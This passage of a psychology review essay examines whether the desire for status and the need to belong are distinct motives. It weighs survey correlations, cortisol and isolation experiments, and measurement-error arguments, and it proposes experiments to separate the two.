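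One interpretation is that people feared looking incompetent, which would be a concern about status. They were doing arithmetic and giving speeches, usually for strangers whose friendship they had little reason to want. Being outperformed also predicted a rise in cortisol about as well as having an audience did. A person who does worse than a stranger at arithmetic loses rank without necessarily being liked any less.

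The other reading is that they feared rejection. Dickerson and Kemeny themselves say that such situations carry a risk of rejection, and that people who lose others' esteem may find it harder to make friends. A silent panel may seem unfriendly as well as critical. Exclusion can also raise cortisol without a test of ability. The review includes a study by Laura Stroud and colleagues in which social exclusion raised it by 0.47, although only 22 people took part.

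The tasks fit the first reading somewhat better, because they tested ability. But Dickerson and Kemeny's theory is that people want to protect a "social self" that includes esteem, status and acceptance, and they did not set out to choose between the two readings. They also did not compare friendly audiences with unfriendly ones. The evidence of a concern for status would be much better if a friendly panel that thought little of someone's arithmetic still raised his cortisol.

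Dickerson and Kemeny also cite research on animals. Monkeys that fall from a dominant to a subordinate position, for example, have higher cortisol. But monkeys hold rank largely through threats, so this is evidence about dominance.

They suggest that shame may link other people's judgement to cortisol. Miller (2009) was more cautious about such claims. Commenting on a later meta-analysis, he agreed that its cortisol results were consistent with Dickerson and Kemeny's, but he thought it charitable to conclude that thoughts, emotions and the body produce one coordinated response.

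### How to isolate each motive

A better experiment would need to vary liking and respect separately, and both would have to come from people who had met the participant. Suppose four strangers spend an hour solving problems together. Each then gets two randomly assigned ratings, supposedly from the other three. One rating is for how much the others enjoyed the person's company and would like to meet again, and the other is for how much they valued the person's ideas. Some participants would get no ratings, to show whether good ratings help or bad ones hurt.

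The researchers would then ask participants matching questions about how liked and how respected they felt. If a low rating for their ideas also made people feel disliked, the experiment would not have separated the two.

The experiment would also have to give everyone equal pay and equal time to speak, and it could not use the ratings to choose a leader, because leadership brings power. Participants should privately learn their true scores on the problems. Otherwise, people whose ideas got a low rating might feel bad because they now thought they were incompetent, even if they didn't care about anyone's respect.

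This would show whether liking and respect have separate effects, but people might still want respect as a way to gain acceptance. To test that, the researchers could offer a remedy after the bad ratings. Some participants would have a friendly chat with a stranger who showed no interest in their abilities. Others would meet a stranger who asked for their advice but was otherwise cool towards them.

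If a friendly chat helped only people who felt disliked, and a request for advice helped only people who felt disrespected, that would be good evidence for two motives. If a friendly chat also cured the hurt of disrespect, but a request for advice did nothing for people who felt disliked, that would suggest people mind disrespect mainly because it threatens acceptance.

Such an experiment would need many participants, because it would test whether each remedy's effect depends on the kind of loss. Hartgerink and colleagues suggest recruiting online to get the thousands of people that such comparisons can require. Online recruitment is easy with Cyberball, but much harder when strangers have to spend an hour together before they can believe what the others supposedly think of them.

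## How much people want each, and whether having it ends the wanting

Most research on self-esteem and well-being measures how much acceptance or status people have, or think they have, rather than how much they want. Baumeister and Leary predicted that people with enough close relationships would make less effort to find more, which psychologists call satiation. If the need to belong satiates but the desire for status does not, that is a reason to think they are separate motives.

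### Measuring what people want

Researchers usually measure the wish for acceptance with the *Need to Belong Scale* (Leary, Kelly and colleagues, 2005). People rate ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One is "I want other people to accept me". Others concern worry, such as "I seldom worry about whether other people care about me", where disagreeing raises the score. So a high score can mean that someone is keen to have company or is afraid of losing it.

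*Construct validity of the need to belong scale* (2013) reports nine studies of the scale. People with high scores reacted more emotionally to rejection. They tended to be more extraverted, agreeable and neurotic, as one would expect if the scale picks up both eagerness for acceptance and worry about it. But people whose wish for acceptance was going unmet scored no higher than anyone else. The scale therefore seems to measure how much acceptance a person generally wants rather than how much they currently lack.

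Neel, Kenrick and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Differences in Fundamental Social Motives*, introduced the Fundamental Social Motives Inventory, a questionnaire that covers acceptance, status and other motives such as avoiding disease and caring for family. It has 11 sets of six statements. Three sets concern affiliation: enjoying groups, preferring time alone, and worrying about exclusion. The last of these is close to the Need to Belong Scale. Moshkforoush, in *Correlations of Fundamental Social Motives with Personality Measures and Life History Variables*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the two, though only about half of the 34 participants filled in both. The status statements include "I want to be in a position of leadership", so they mix a wish for respect with a wish for power.

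Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) gave this inventory to 15,915 people for *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*. The table shows average scores, on a scale from 1 to 7, for a few countries in the first wave.

| | Enjoying groups | Worry about exclusion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 5.03 | 4.17 | 3.91 |
| China | 5.12 | 5.26 | 5.08 |
| Colombia | 4.93 | 3.76 | 4.48 |
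| Germany | 5.07 | 4.44 | 4.27 |

These results don't establish that people want company more than status. Almost anyone will agree that getting along with others matters, but people may be reluctant to say that others should respect their rank, because it sounds vain. The samples also included many students and paid online volunteers, so they may not represent their countries.

Asking people to rank their goals avoids the problem that some statements are easier to agree with than others, but the order changes with the question. In a survey described in *Corrigendum: Family Matters* (Ko, Pick and colleagues, 2021), 3,214 adults ranked ten goals by their importance in their current lives, putting family goals first and finding a new partner last. When researchers asked another 565 people what they would be doing if they were fulfilling their own potential, status came first. Neither method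 gives a simple answer to how much people want status compared with acceptance.

### Do the two wants go together?

Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018), in *Where I Am and Where I Want to Be*, used matching ten-statement scales to measure how much people want status and how much they want acceptance. The status scale includes "Above all, I want to be successful", and the acceptance scale includes "Above all, I want to be accepted". They also measured how respected and how accepted people felt. The 680 participants are probably the same people as in the group's second 2016 survey, since the sample size and the correlation between feeling respected and feeling accepted are identical. Mahadevan and Jordan (2021), in *Desperately Seeking Status*, used the same scales in two new samples.

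The next table shows how strongly the two wants correlated, before and after the standard correction for measurement error, and how each want correlated with what people felt they already had.

| Sample | People | The two wants | The two wants, corrected | Wanting status and feeling respected | Wanting acceptance and feeling accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahadevan and colleagues | 680 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
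| Mahadevan and Jordan, first | 309 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Mahadevan and Jordan, second | 367 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.04 (not significant) |

People who want status more also tend to want acceptance more. On the corrected figures, the two desires share between 26 and 64 per cent of their variance. Mahadevan and Jordan suggest that both reflect a common wish for social validation, and that some people also pursue one to get the other.

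The wording of the scales may exaggerate the overlap between the desires for status and acceptance. People who agreed that they wanted status above all else often said the same about acceptance, though both can't be true. Some of them may tend to agree with strong statements whatever the topic. Matching scales make the two desires easier to compare, but they also make this tendency more likely to raise the correlation.

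The overlap is much smaller in a German questionnaire with different wording. *Assessing 16 Fundamental Motives With Fewer Than 50 Items* reports that an affiliation motive correlated at 0.78 with wanting social acceptance, but at most weakly with wanting status. Wanting status correlated more strongly with motives for power (0.64) and achievement (0.52). The overlap seems to depend a good deal on how researchers ask about the two wants.

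### What each want predicts

People who feel respected or accepted tend to have better psychological health, but Mahadevan and colleagues found that people who more strongly want respect or acceptance tend to have worse psychological health. The adjusted figures below are standardised coefficients that control for the other desire and for how respected and accepted people felt.

| | Wanting status | Wanting acceptance |
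|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | −0.09 | −0.27 |
| Self-esteem, adjusted | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Anxiety | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Anxiety, adjusted | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The links remained after the researchers adjusted for how much belonging and status people felt they had, and people who felt they had more status wanted it more. Both findings count against the explanation that people want these things most when they lack them. Another possible explanation is that caring a lot about other people's opinions makes someone anxious, but causation could equally run the other way, since an anxious person has more reason to look for reassurance.

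The researchers also expected that feeling disrespected or unaccepted would matter more to people who wanted respect or acceptance more, but it did not for either motive. That's surprising if wanting is like an appetite, because hungrier people should mind missing a meal more. It also fits poorly with the finding that people who score high on the Need to Belong Scale react more strongly to rejection. The scales may differ, or people's general sense of how accepted they are may be too blunt a measure to show the effect.

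The two wants differ more clearly in the personality traits that go with them. Mahadevan and Jordan distinguished grandiose narcissists, who are bold and immodest, from vulnerable narcissists, who are withdrawn and insecure. People with a stronger desire for status scored higher on both kinds of narcissism, whether or not the researchers adjusted for the desire for acceptance. People with a stronger desire for acceptance also scored higher on vulnerable narcissism. After the researchers adjusted for the desire for status, the desire for acceptance was negatively related to grandiose narcissism in one sample (−0.28) and slightly positively related to it in the other (0.10).

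Mahadevan and Jordan (2025), in *Climbing the Dark Ladder*, extended this to Machiavellianism (a tendency to be cynical and manipulative) and psychopathy (which involves callousness and recklessness). They surveyed 591 people in two samples. The desire for status predicted higher scores on both traits and on grandiose narcissism, after adjusting for the desire for acceptance. The desire for acceptance, after adjusting for the desire for status, predicted none of the three in the first sample and lower Machiavellianism in the second.

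They suggest that people with these traits may want to be liked mainly because it helps them gain status. If so, some people's wish for acceptance comes partly from their wish for status, rather than the reverse. The surveys can't confirm this, because nobody asked participants why they wanted to be liked. But they show that two people who want approval equally badly can be very different, depending on whether they want affection or admiration.

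### Does wanting fall as having rises?

In the survey of 680 people, those who felt less accepted wanted acceptance slightly more, while those who felt more respected wanted status more. Mahadevan and colleagues conclude that people try to make up for a lack of acceptance but try to add to the status they already have. The researchers see this as support for sociometer theory and hierometer theory, and as evidence against Barkow's theory.

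The part of this contrast about acceptance is unreliable, which weakens it as evidence for two motives. A correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how much people want acceptance. Feeling disrespected was also linked to wanting acceptance exactly as strongly as feeling unaccepted was. In the two later samples, the correlation between feeling accepted and wanting acceptance was slightly positive. The average across all three samples, weighted by sample size, is about −0.01.

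The link between having status and wanting it did reappear, and was stronger than before. Narcissism may explain some of it, because narcissists both want admiration and believe they already get it. In the first 2021 sample, grandiose narcissism correlated at 0.60 with wanting status and 0.39 with feeling respected. The correlation between wanting and having, adjusted for narcissism, is

(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.39) ÷ √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.39²)) ≈ 0.23

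The same calculation for the second sample reduces 0.45 to about 0.14. This reduction may be too large, since some measures of narcissism include a wish for acclaim. Still, the raw figures probably overstate the link between being respected and wanting more respect.

Even a reliable correlation across people wouldn't show what happens within one person. People with large appetites eat more, so wanting food and eating a lot may go together across a population, even though each meal leaves a person less hungry. Similarly, ambitious people probably work harder for respect and get more of it. That would produce a positive correlation between wanting status and having it, even if each success left them a little more content.

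Some motives do weaken on questionnaires once people have what they want. Ko and colleagues compared 6,869 people in long-term relationships with 5,177 who were not. Those with a partner scored 1.21 standard deviations lower on wanting to find one, equivalent to a correlation of about −0.5. No comparable drop appears for acceptance, but most people in the survey of 680 already felt fairly well accepted, with an average of 3.75 out of 5. If people need only a minimum of acceptance, as Baumeister and Leary propose, most participants may already have had it, and a survey with few friendless people would miss the effect.

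The same data also give a rough test of whether people want status only to gain acceptance. If they did, those who already felt accepted should have wanted status less, but they did not. The correlations between feeling accepted and wanting status were 0.01, 0.08 and 0.13. As before, differences between people could hide what happens within each person.

### Does belonging satiate?

Baumeister and Leary also offered more direct evidence of satiation, which they called tentative. Ladd Wheeler and John Nezlek found in 1977 that students had most of their meaningful interactions with the same few people, about six on average, even though a large campus let them meet new people every day. Robert Milardo and his colleagues found in 1983 that people saw less of their friends as a romantic relationship became more serious. Both findings fit the idea that people stop looking for more relationships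 once they have enough, but limited time could also explain them. A woman who spends every evening with a new boyfriend may still want to see her friends as much as before.

Baumeister and Leary also cite evidence that a new relationship can make up for a lost one. Graham Spanier and Robert Casto reported in 1979 that separated and divorced people adjusted better if they had formed a new relationship. However, people who are coping well probably find new partners more easily. The make-believe families that women form in prison are better evidence that people replace lost ties, though the replacement is only partial.

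Experiments on isolation avoid some of these difficulties. In 2020, Livia Tomova and her colleagues had 40 adults spend ten hours without any social contact and, on another day, ten hours without food. After isolation the participants felt lonely and craved company. Brain scans showed that a region of the midbrain responded more to pictures of people socialising when participants had been isolated, and more to pictures of food when they had fasted. The researchers compared the same people under both conditions, so differences in appetite between people can't explain the result.

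Research on mice gives the clearest evidence of a regulated need. Mice that have been alone interact more than usual when they meet others again, and then settle down. In 2025, Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and their colleagues identified two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also helps control hunger and thirst. One group became active during isolation and made mice seek company. The other became active when the mice were reunited and reduced the seeking. Company had this effect only if the mice touched one another.

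These experiments show that going without company makes people and mice want it, and that mice want it less once they have had some. But company differs from acceptance, and contact alone doesn't satisfy lonely people. Mice that have had enough touch are also a poor model for people who are unsure whether their colleagues like them. There is good evidence that social contact reduces the desire for company in the short term, but much less evidence that people who feel accepted stop wanting more acceptance.

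Rank may also affect the need for contact. In 2016, Gillian Matthews, Kay Tye and their colleagues studied neurons that help produce the burst of sociability mice show after isolation. They found that how much these neurons affected a mouse's behaviour depended on its rank in the group. Mice hold rank by dominance, so we can infer little about respect from this result, but it is a reason not to assume that the need for company works independently of social position.

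### Does status make people want more of it?

In most experiments on status, researchers give people status and watch what they do. Nobody has made people go without respect for ten hours and then measured how much they crave it.

In *Groups Reward Individual Sacrifice*, Robb Willer (2009) found that people gained status by contributing to their group, and that those who received status for contributing went on to give more. This may suggest that a little status did not satisfy them, since they might otherwise have given less. But they had also just learned that the group rewards generosity, and they came to see the group more favourably, so they may have given more out of goodwill.

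In *Differentiating the Effects of Status and Power* (2012), Steven Blader and Ya-Ru Chen ran five studies and found that people with status treated others more fairly, while people with power treated them less fairly. In one study, the effect of status depended on how much people cared about status in general. People with status probably behave well because they know others can withdraw their respect.

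In *Holding Your Place* (2010), Nathan Pettit, Kevyn Yong and Sandra Spataro compared people who might lose status with people who might gain it. Those who might lose it valued it more and would pay more for it.

All three sets of results suggest that people with status still care about it, but none shows that they want more. They may only want to keep what they have. That wouldn't distinguish status from belonging, because people also resist losing friends and spouses.

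The best evidence that having status increases the desire for it comes from *The Possession of High Status Strengthens the Status Motive* (Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps, 2020). Across five studies, people with higher status in their groups wanted high status more than people with lower status did. This was also true when the researchers assigned status at random, so the result can't be due only to ambitious people gaining more status.

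Anderson, Hildreth and Sharps found that confidence was part of the reason. People with high status thought they could get it or keep it, and people with low status were less sure. Someone with no chance of promotion may tell himself he never wanted it. If so, having status makes people more willing to pursue it but doesn't increase how much they would enjoy it. Confidence could affect the pursuit of belonging in the same way, since people who expect rejection often stop looking for friends.

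People of low status may also have a reason to hide what they want. *Be careful what you wish for* reports that people who seem to desire status receive less of it. An unpopular junior employee who admits to wanting admiration risks losing what little he has, while a respected manager can probably admit it safely. Anonymous questionnaires reduce this problem, but people may hide the wish even from themselves.

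### Wanting more than others have

A wish for rank could also be hard to satisfy because rank depends on how other people do. A person who wants to be more respected than his colleagues can achieve that and then lose it when they improve, even if he does no worse. He might therefore keep striving even if he was perfectly content each time he came first.

To test how much people care about their relative position, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway (1998), in *Is More Always Better?*, asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between imaginary worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000, with prices the same in both. About half chose the lower income. Respondents cared most about their relative position when the choice concerned attractiveness or praise from a supervisor, and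 least when it concerned holidays.

The answers about praise suggest that people want more approval than others get, as well as more approval overall. However, a supervisor's praise can affect who gets promoted, so people may care about relative praise for practical reasons. Attractiveness helps people find friends and partners as well as admirers, so someone who wants to be loved may wish to come out ahead of others, just as someone who wants status does.

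Not everyone wants to rank above others. When Anderson and Hildreth had people choose between two imaginary groups in which they would have the same amount of status, a quarter chose the one where they would rank below average. Some may have answered carelessly. Others may have wanted impressive colleagues, either to learn from them or because their acceptance seems worth more. Unlike members of real groups, the participants had little reason to feel obliged to take a low rank, because they answered privately and the groups were imaginary.

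In the same survey, people who said they wanted status more were only slightly more likely to choose the group in which they would outrank others, and even that link was unreliable. It disappeared when the question was which group would make them happier. This is a reason to be careful with scales of status aspiration, since someone can score high on them and still care more about being respected than about rank.

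### How to find out

Following the same people over time would separate how much someone usually wants acceptance or status from how much they want it at a given moment. Researchers could recruit people who had just moved to a new town for work and ask them every fortnight how accepted and respected they felt, and how much they wanted more of each. They could then compare each person's answers with that person's own average. Ratings from colleagues would help identify people who wrongly believe that others admire them.

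An experiment could test whether receiving friendliness or admiration causes people to want less of it. Over several meetings, members of a small group would receive different numbers of friendly or admiring messages from one another, from none to a great many. The researchers would then ask how much time or money each person would give up for one more message. If people offered less for another friendly message as they received more of them, but just as much for another admiring one, that would be good evidence that getting more satisfies the need to belong but not the desire for status.

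Everyone would need the same guaranteed chance of getting the extra message, so that confidence couldn't affect how much they would pay for it. Some participants would learn that the others had received just as much admiration as they had. If only those who had received more than the others became content, people had wanted rank. And if receiving a lot of friendliness also made people willing to pay less for admiration, they had probably wanted to be admired partly in order to be liked.

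## Whether the wish for status comes from the need to belong

Experiments suggest that respect raises people's self-esteem even when they don't expect to be liked, but this doesn't settle why they want respect. They might want it only because it usually helps them to be accepted, much as people want money for what it buys. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. Status helps people to be accepted.
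2. People seek status for that reason.
3. People who were sure of being accepted would stop seeking status.

Someone can accept the first two premises and reject the third. For example, a student may work hard partly to please her parents and partly to be admired. She would still want to be admired even if her parents promised to love her whatever her marks.

According to Anderson and colleagues, Kennon Sheldon holds that the desire for status is a by-product of the need to belong, and so do Leary, Jongman-Sereno and Diebels. Leary and Gabriel are more cautious. They write that people develop and display their skills "in part" to be valued and accepted, which commits them to some version of the first two premises but not to the third.

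### Does status bring acceptance?

The wish for status often comes from the need to belong. Leary and Gabriel point out that people want friends and group members who are good at things, even gardening, car repair or brewing beer. A man who can mend his neighbours' cars will probably get more invitations than one who can't. But Leary and Gabriel say only that status sometimes increases relational value, meaning how much others value their relationship with a person.

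Competence, for example, seems to bring more respect than affection. In studies that Anderson and colleagues cite, ratings of a person's competence correlated at 0.72 with their status but at only 0.23 with how much others liked them. The two figures come from different studies, so the comparison is rough. Other researchers have found that people sometimes like a less competent person more and tend to choose friends of about their own ability.

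Some people deal with this by playing dumb. Leary and Gabriel suspect that such people most often want to be accepted by someone their knowledge might put off. They put acceptance first, as the argument implies. But the first premise clearly has exceptions, and anyone who wanted status only for the sake of acceptance should give it up in every such case.

### Power, fame and achievement

Baumeister and Leary took their account of power from a 1962 article by the political theorist Hans Morgenthau, who argued that people pursue both love and power to escape loneliness. Lovers try to remove the barrier between themselves and another person by mutual consent, while rulers try to remove it by imposing their will. Power often fails to cure the loneliness, which Morgenthau thought was why rulers demand love from their subjects as well as obedience. Baumeister and Leary conclude that the need to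 belong is a major source of the desire for power.

Morgenthau interpreted the behavior of rulers but did not test what they want. A ruler who demands love as well as obedience may simply want both. Power also differs from respect, so even if Morgenthau was right about power, people might want respect for some other reason.

Baumeister and Leary say something similar about fame, citing the historian Leo Braudy, who traced the desire for it to a "dream of acceptance", the hope that others will embrace and seek out a famous person for the rest of his life. They add that this hope is often illusory. By their own definition it nearly always must be, since belonging requires frequent contact with people who care about you, and most fans never meet the famous person they admire. Someone who sought fame to belong would be making a mistake. People do make such mistakes, but it would help to know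 whether those who seek fame lose interest in it once they have close friends.

Leary and Gabriel extend the argument to achievement. They ask readers to imagine that excellence suddenly brought indifference, less respect or ostracism, and expect that people would then care much less about achieving. That seems right, but it doesn't show whether people want respect for the sake of acceptance, because the imagined change removes both respect and acceptance. A better test would be to imagine that excellence still brought respect but no longer brought friends. Many people would probably try less hard, but some wouldn't.

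They also cite research on students. Urdan and Mestas found in 2006 that students who wanted to outperform others gave reasons such as impressing people, gaining respect, raising their status, and building or keeping ties with family and friends. In three studies of Korean students, Lee and Bong found that the most common reasons for wanting to do well were ones they labeled social status. Leary and Gabriel object to that label because the goals included acceptance as well as status. If they are right, the Korean results can't show which of the two the students wanted. Urdan and Mestas's students mentioned both respect and social ties, but that doesn't show that they wanted one for the sake of the other.

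### Insecure people and expensive houses

If people seek status in order to be accepted, making them less sure of acceptance should make them want status more. In *Anxious aspirations*, Gąsiorowska, Folwarczny and Otterbring (2026) tested something close to this in six studies with 4,456 people from five countries. They focused on attachment anxiety, a persistent fear of being rejected or abandoned by loved ones, and compared it with attachment avoidance, a tendency to keep other people at a distance.

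*New psychology study links relationship insecurity to the pursuit of wealth* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two experiments. In one, some participants recalled a relationship in which the other person didn't want to get as close as they did, while others recalled one in which they themselves were uncomfortable with closeness. They all then rated how much they wanted various cars. Those who had recalled a reluctant partner wanted high-status cars more than the others did. But the experiment had no neutral group, so part of the difference may be because thinking about unwanted closeness made people want such cars less.

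The other experiment had a better comparison group, whose members recalled a bad experience with a stranger. Participants also imagined meeting someone they wanted to date. Some read that three other people wanted to date the same person, some that they had no rivals, and some read nothing about rivals. Participants then rated houses.

The *Supplemental Material For Anxious Aspirations* reports that recalling an insecure relationship had almost no effect on the ratings overall (a standardised coefficient of 0.02, not significant), but produced a very small increase in the preference for high-status houses over medium-status ones (0.06). The second result is more relevant, because a wish for status should affect ratings of high-status houses more.

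The researchers' surveys raise a more serious difficulty. In one, with nearly 1,000 people in Britain and South Africa, attachment anxiety (fear of abandonment) correlated at 0.33 with seeking status through dominance but at −0.12 with seeking it through prestige. More anxious participants tended to be keener to get their way by intimidating others, but slightly less keen to earn respect. The link to prestige was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age. Either way, the survey provides no evidence that attachment anxiety makes people want the freely given respect that this dispute is about.

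The results for avoidance fit the derivation argument somewhat better. People who kept others at a distance were less interested in prestige (−0.32), as one would expect if people want respect in order to get close to others. But people who don't care for company may have less interest in anything other people can give them, including respect.

Gąsiorowska and colleagues attribute the link between anxiety and status to rivalry with people of one's own sex, and write that materialism does not explain it. Their supplement gives reason to doubt this, because in a survey of about 750 people, the estimated path from anxiety to buying things for status was more than twice as strong through materialism as through rivalry. The same researchers had earlier examined materialism as an explanation in Gasiorowska, Folwarczny and Otterbring (2022), *Anxious and status signaling*. In Christiansen (2026),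 *The fear of being abandoned can drive us to chase after social*, Otterbring says only that rivalry matters at least as much as materialism.

Even if rivalry is part of the explanation, it suggests a narrower motive than the need to belong. If someone buys a big house to outdo rivals for a partner, we learn little about whether people want their colleagues' respect in order to have friends.

The researchers' own interpretation also differs from the derivation argument. They think anxious people use status to compensate for insecure relationships. In Christiansen's account, status takes the place of close relationships, and Otterbring doubts that pursuing it cures the insecurity. Seeking a substitute for close relationships is different from seeking a means to them. For example, a man might buy a house so that his girlfriend will stay. If he buys it because he has given up on being loved,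 he must want the house, or the admiration it brings, for some other reason. So if insecure people seek status as compensation, that is a reason to think status appeals to them in its own right.

An experiment could test whether insecure people want status as a means of keeping their partner or as a substitute for belonging. Researchers would tell some insecure participants that their partner doesn't care about status. These participants should lose interest in status if they wanted it to keep the partner, but the information should make little difference if they wanted it as a substitute.

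### Would people stop wanting status?

Baumeister and Leary think the first few close relationships matter most. They write that having two instead of none may make an enormous difference to someone's health and happiness, while having eight instead of six may make very little. If people want status only because they want to be accepted, then a woman with a loving husband and six good friends should have little desire for status.

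Leary and Gabriel give a reason she might want it anyway. Nobody's relational value is permanently secure, because misconduct, incompetence or an embarrassing disclosure can threaten it, so people have to keep maintaining it. This is plausible for her job, where colleagues may stop including her if she stops being useful. It is less plausible for her husband and friends. If they really value their relationships with her highly, they would value her nearly as much without her achievements.

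If nobody can ever be sure of acceptance, no one can test the third premise directly. But researchers can test a weaker version, that people who feel more accepted want status less. People who felt more accepted did not want status less in the survey by Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2018) or in two later samples. These results don't support the third premise, though an individual's wish for status might still fall as they come to feel more accepted.

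### Adjusting for acceptance

Anderson and colleagues give two replies to the argument that the wish for status comes from the need to belong. One is that status predicts well-being even after researchers adjust for acceptance. If status mattered only because it brought acceptance, they reason, a more respected person should be no happier than a less respected one who was equally accepted.

The trouble with this reply is that researchers can't measure acceptance perfectly. Suppose that only acceptance affects well-being, with a standardised effect of 0.5, and that status has no effect at all. Acceptance and status correlate at 0.6. Researchers measure status perfectly, but their acceptance scale has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variance in its scores reflects real differences in acceptance. The correlations they find will then be:

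- status and well-being: 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30
- acceptance scores and well-being: 0.5 × √0.7 ≈ 0.42
- acceptance scores and status: 0.6 × √0.7 ≈ 0.50

When they adjust for acceptance scores, the coefficient for status is

(0.30 − 0.42 × 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50²) ≈ 0.12

Two people with the same score on an acceptance scale can differ in how accepted they really are, and the one with higher status is probably more accepted. Status therefore partly measures the acceptance that the scale missed, so it can seem to improve well-being even if it has no effect of its own.

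This false effect would be statistically significant in around half of surveys of about 300 people, and in about 95 per cent of surveys of 1,000. A very large sample like Tay and Diener's therefore gives no protection against the error, because it makes the estimate more precise without making it more accurate.

More reliable scales reduce the problem. In the same example, the false coefficient falls to 0.08 if the acceptance scale has a reliability of 0.8, and to 0.04 if the reliability is 0.9.

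Some of the reported effects of status could easily be errors of this kind. In the national sample that Anderson, Kraus and colleagues studied, status had a coefficient of 0.09 after adjusting for acceptance and several other variables, which is smaller than the false effect in the example. Other results are too large to be explained this way. Huo and colleagues corrected for measurement error and still found that status predicted pupils' well-being at 0.20. In one of the surveys by Mahadevan's group, the coefficient for status was 0.31, but the scales had reliabilities of about 0.88, which would produce a false coefficient of only around 0.06 if acceptance had an effect of 0.5.

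These corrections deal only with random error, however, and a reliable scale can still leave out a kind of acceptance that matters. If a scale measures how accepted a man feels by people in general, but his happiness depends mostly on his wife's acceptance, then adjusting for his score won't remove the effect of her acceptance. If she also accepts him more when his colleagues respect him, the analysis will attribute some of that effect to his status.

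Marc Fournier's study of pupils in grades 7 to 11 partly avoids this problem because he measured acceptance in two ways, so he was less likely to miss a large part of it. According to Anderson and colleagues, he adjusted for how much classmates liked spending time with each pupil and for the pupil's answers to 40 questions about social support. Pupils whose classmates gave them higher status still had higher self-esteem and less depression.

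Experiments that vary status and acceptance separately avoid the problem. If researchers assign the two at random, people who get high status are no more likely than others to get acceptance. The correlation of 0.6 in the example becomes zero, so the researchers don't need to adjust for acceptance. The false coefficient also becomes zero, however badly they measure acceptance.

But researchers do have to make sure that good news about status doesn't also make people expect to be liked. If it does, adjusting for how accepted participants say they feel brings back the original problem. Leary, Cottrell and Phillips made such an adjustment in 2001, when they tested whether being wanted as a leader raised self-esteem. Mahadevan and colleagues have a stronger case, because students who were told they would be respected didn't expect to be liked more.

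Even a perfect experiment of this kind would show only what status does for people, not why they want it. Someone may take up running purely to lose weight and sleep better too, whether or not he loses any. Similarly, people could seek status purely to be accepted and then enjoy its other benefits. Evidence that status has its own effect on well-being makes it more likely that people want status for its own sake, but doesn't prove that they do.

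### Status at the cost of being liked

The other reply concerns what people do, so it bears more directly on what they want. Anderson and colleagues argue that people pursue status in ways that make others like them less. If people wanted status only to be liked, pursuing it in these ways would be self-defeating.

Self-promotion is one example. In a 1986 experiment by Godfrey, Jones and Lord, participants told to make someone like them agreed with their partner, nodded, smiled and gave compliments. Those trying to seem competent avoided giving compliments, and promoting themselves did not make them better liked. In another experiment, Powers and Zuroff found that people thought a self-promoting stranger more competent but less appealing.

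People also seem to exaggerate their abilities to themselves. In one study, the desire for status predicted overconfidence but the need to belong did not. In a related experiment, participants who had imagined a job with a chance of promotion rated themselves higher than other participants did on skills that bring status in business, such as critical thinking, but not on athletic or artistic ability.

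People may also avoid asking for help because they don't want to look incompetent. Ryan, Hicks and Midgley found that schoolchildren who cared most about social status were more likely to say they didn't ask questions in class, even when they didn't understand the lesson. However, one statement the researchers used to measure concern with status was "It is important to me to belong to the popular group at school". A child who agrees with that statement may keep quiet in order to belong.

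The last example is avoiding the appearance of conformity. People usually like those who agree with them, yet Braver and colleagues found in 1977 that people gave in less to a persuasive speech when a third person was watching than when they were alone with the speaker. Participants may have thought that the observer would like them better if they stood firm. In a study of Californians, residents were reluctant to say that their neighbours had influenced how much energy they saved, although this influence was stronger than any other factor the researchers examined. The residents may not have noticed the influence.

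Someone who thinks the wish for status comes from the need to belong could reply that people refuse help and promote themselves to be accepted, but misjudge the results. This is plausible for refusing help, because few people know that asking a favour can make someone like them more, and many worry about being a nuisance. It is less plausible for self-promotion. The people Godfrey and colleagues asked to make themselves liked didn't boast, so they seem to have known that boasting wouldn't work.

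Another possible reply is that people give up some liking now to get more acceptance later, or from someone else. A junior lawyer who never asks for help may annoy the colleague at the next desk but impress the partners who decide whether she stays. This could explain a lot of behaviour in workplaces, where people accept each other partly for their usefulness. It works less well for a man who boasts to a stranger on a train. He will never see the stranger again, and no one he knows will hear about it.

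Violence is a more extreme case. Wilson and Daly studied killings in Detroit and concluded that fights between men most often turned deadly because one of them thought his status was under threat. The argument typically began over something trivial, such as whose turn it was at a pool table. In a separate survey, nearly half of both men and women said concern for their status or reputation was the main reason for their most recent act of aggression.

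Violence is weaker evidence for a separate wish for respect than boasting is, even though it carries far greater risks. Killing someone over a game of pool is unlikely to win friends, but Baumeister and Leary note that some groups pressure their members to be violent as a condition of acceptance. A man might therefore fight to keep his place among friends who despise weakness. He might also want others to fear him, which is a wish for dominance rather than respect.

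A defender of the derivation argument can explain anything people do for status by suggesting someone whose acceptance they might have wanted, now or in the future. For the argument to rule anything out, the defender has to say when people would stop seeking status if they wanted it only to be accepted. If people know that winning respect won't help them to be accepted by anyone, and still try to win it, they must want something else. The man boasting to a stranger on the train is an example, unless he is boasting from habit.

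### Other ways the two motives could be related

Even if the desire for status doesn't derive from the need to belong, the two motives may not be independent. The need to belong could derive from the desire for status, or both could serve some third motive. In principle, researchers could distinguish these possibilities by guaranteeing people either belonging or status, holding the other constant, and seeing whether they still wanted the other.

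| Relation between the motives | Effect of secure acceptance on the wish for status | Effect of secure status on the wish for acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Status is wanted for the sake of acceptance | Disappears | None |
| Acceptance is wanted for the sake of status | None | Disappears |
| Both serve a third motive | Weakens | Weakens |
| The motives are independent | None | None |

The effects in the third row assume that status and acceptance each partly satisfy the third motive.

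The second possibility, that people want to belong because it brings them status, is the least plausible as a general account. Infants become attached to their caregivers long before they can care about status, and people stay loyal to friends who do nothing for their standing. It may still be true of some relationships. An ambitious man may befriend his boss just to get promoted, and Mahadevan and Jordan suspect that some narcissists want to be liked mainly because it helps them gain status.

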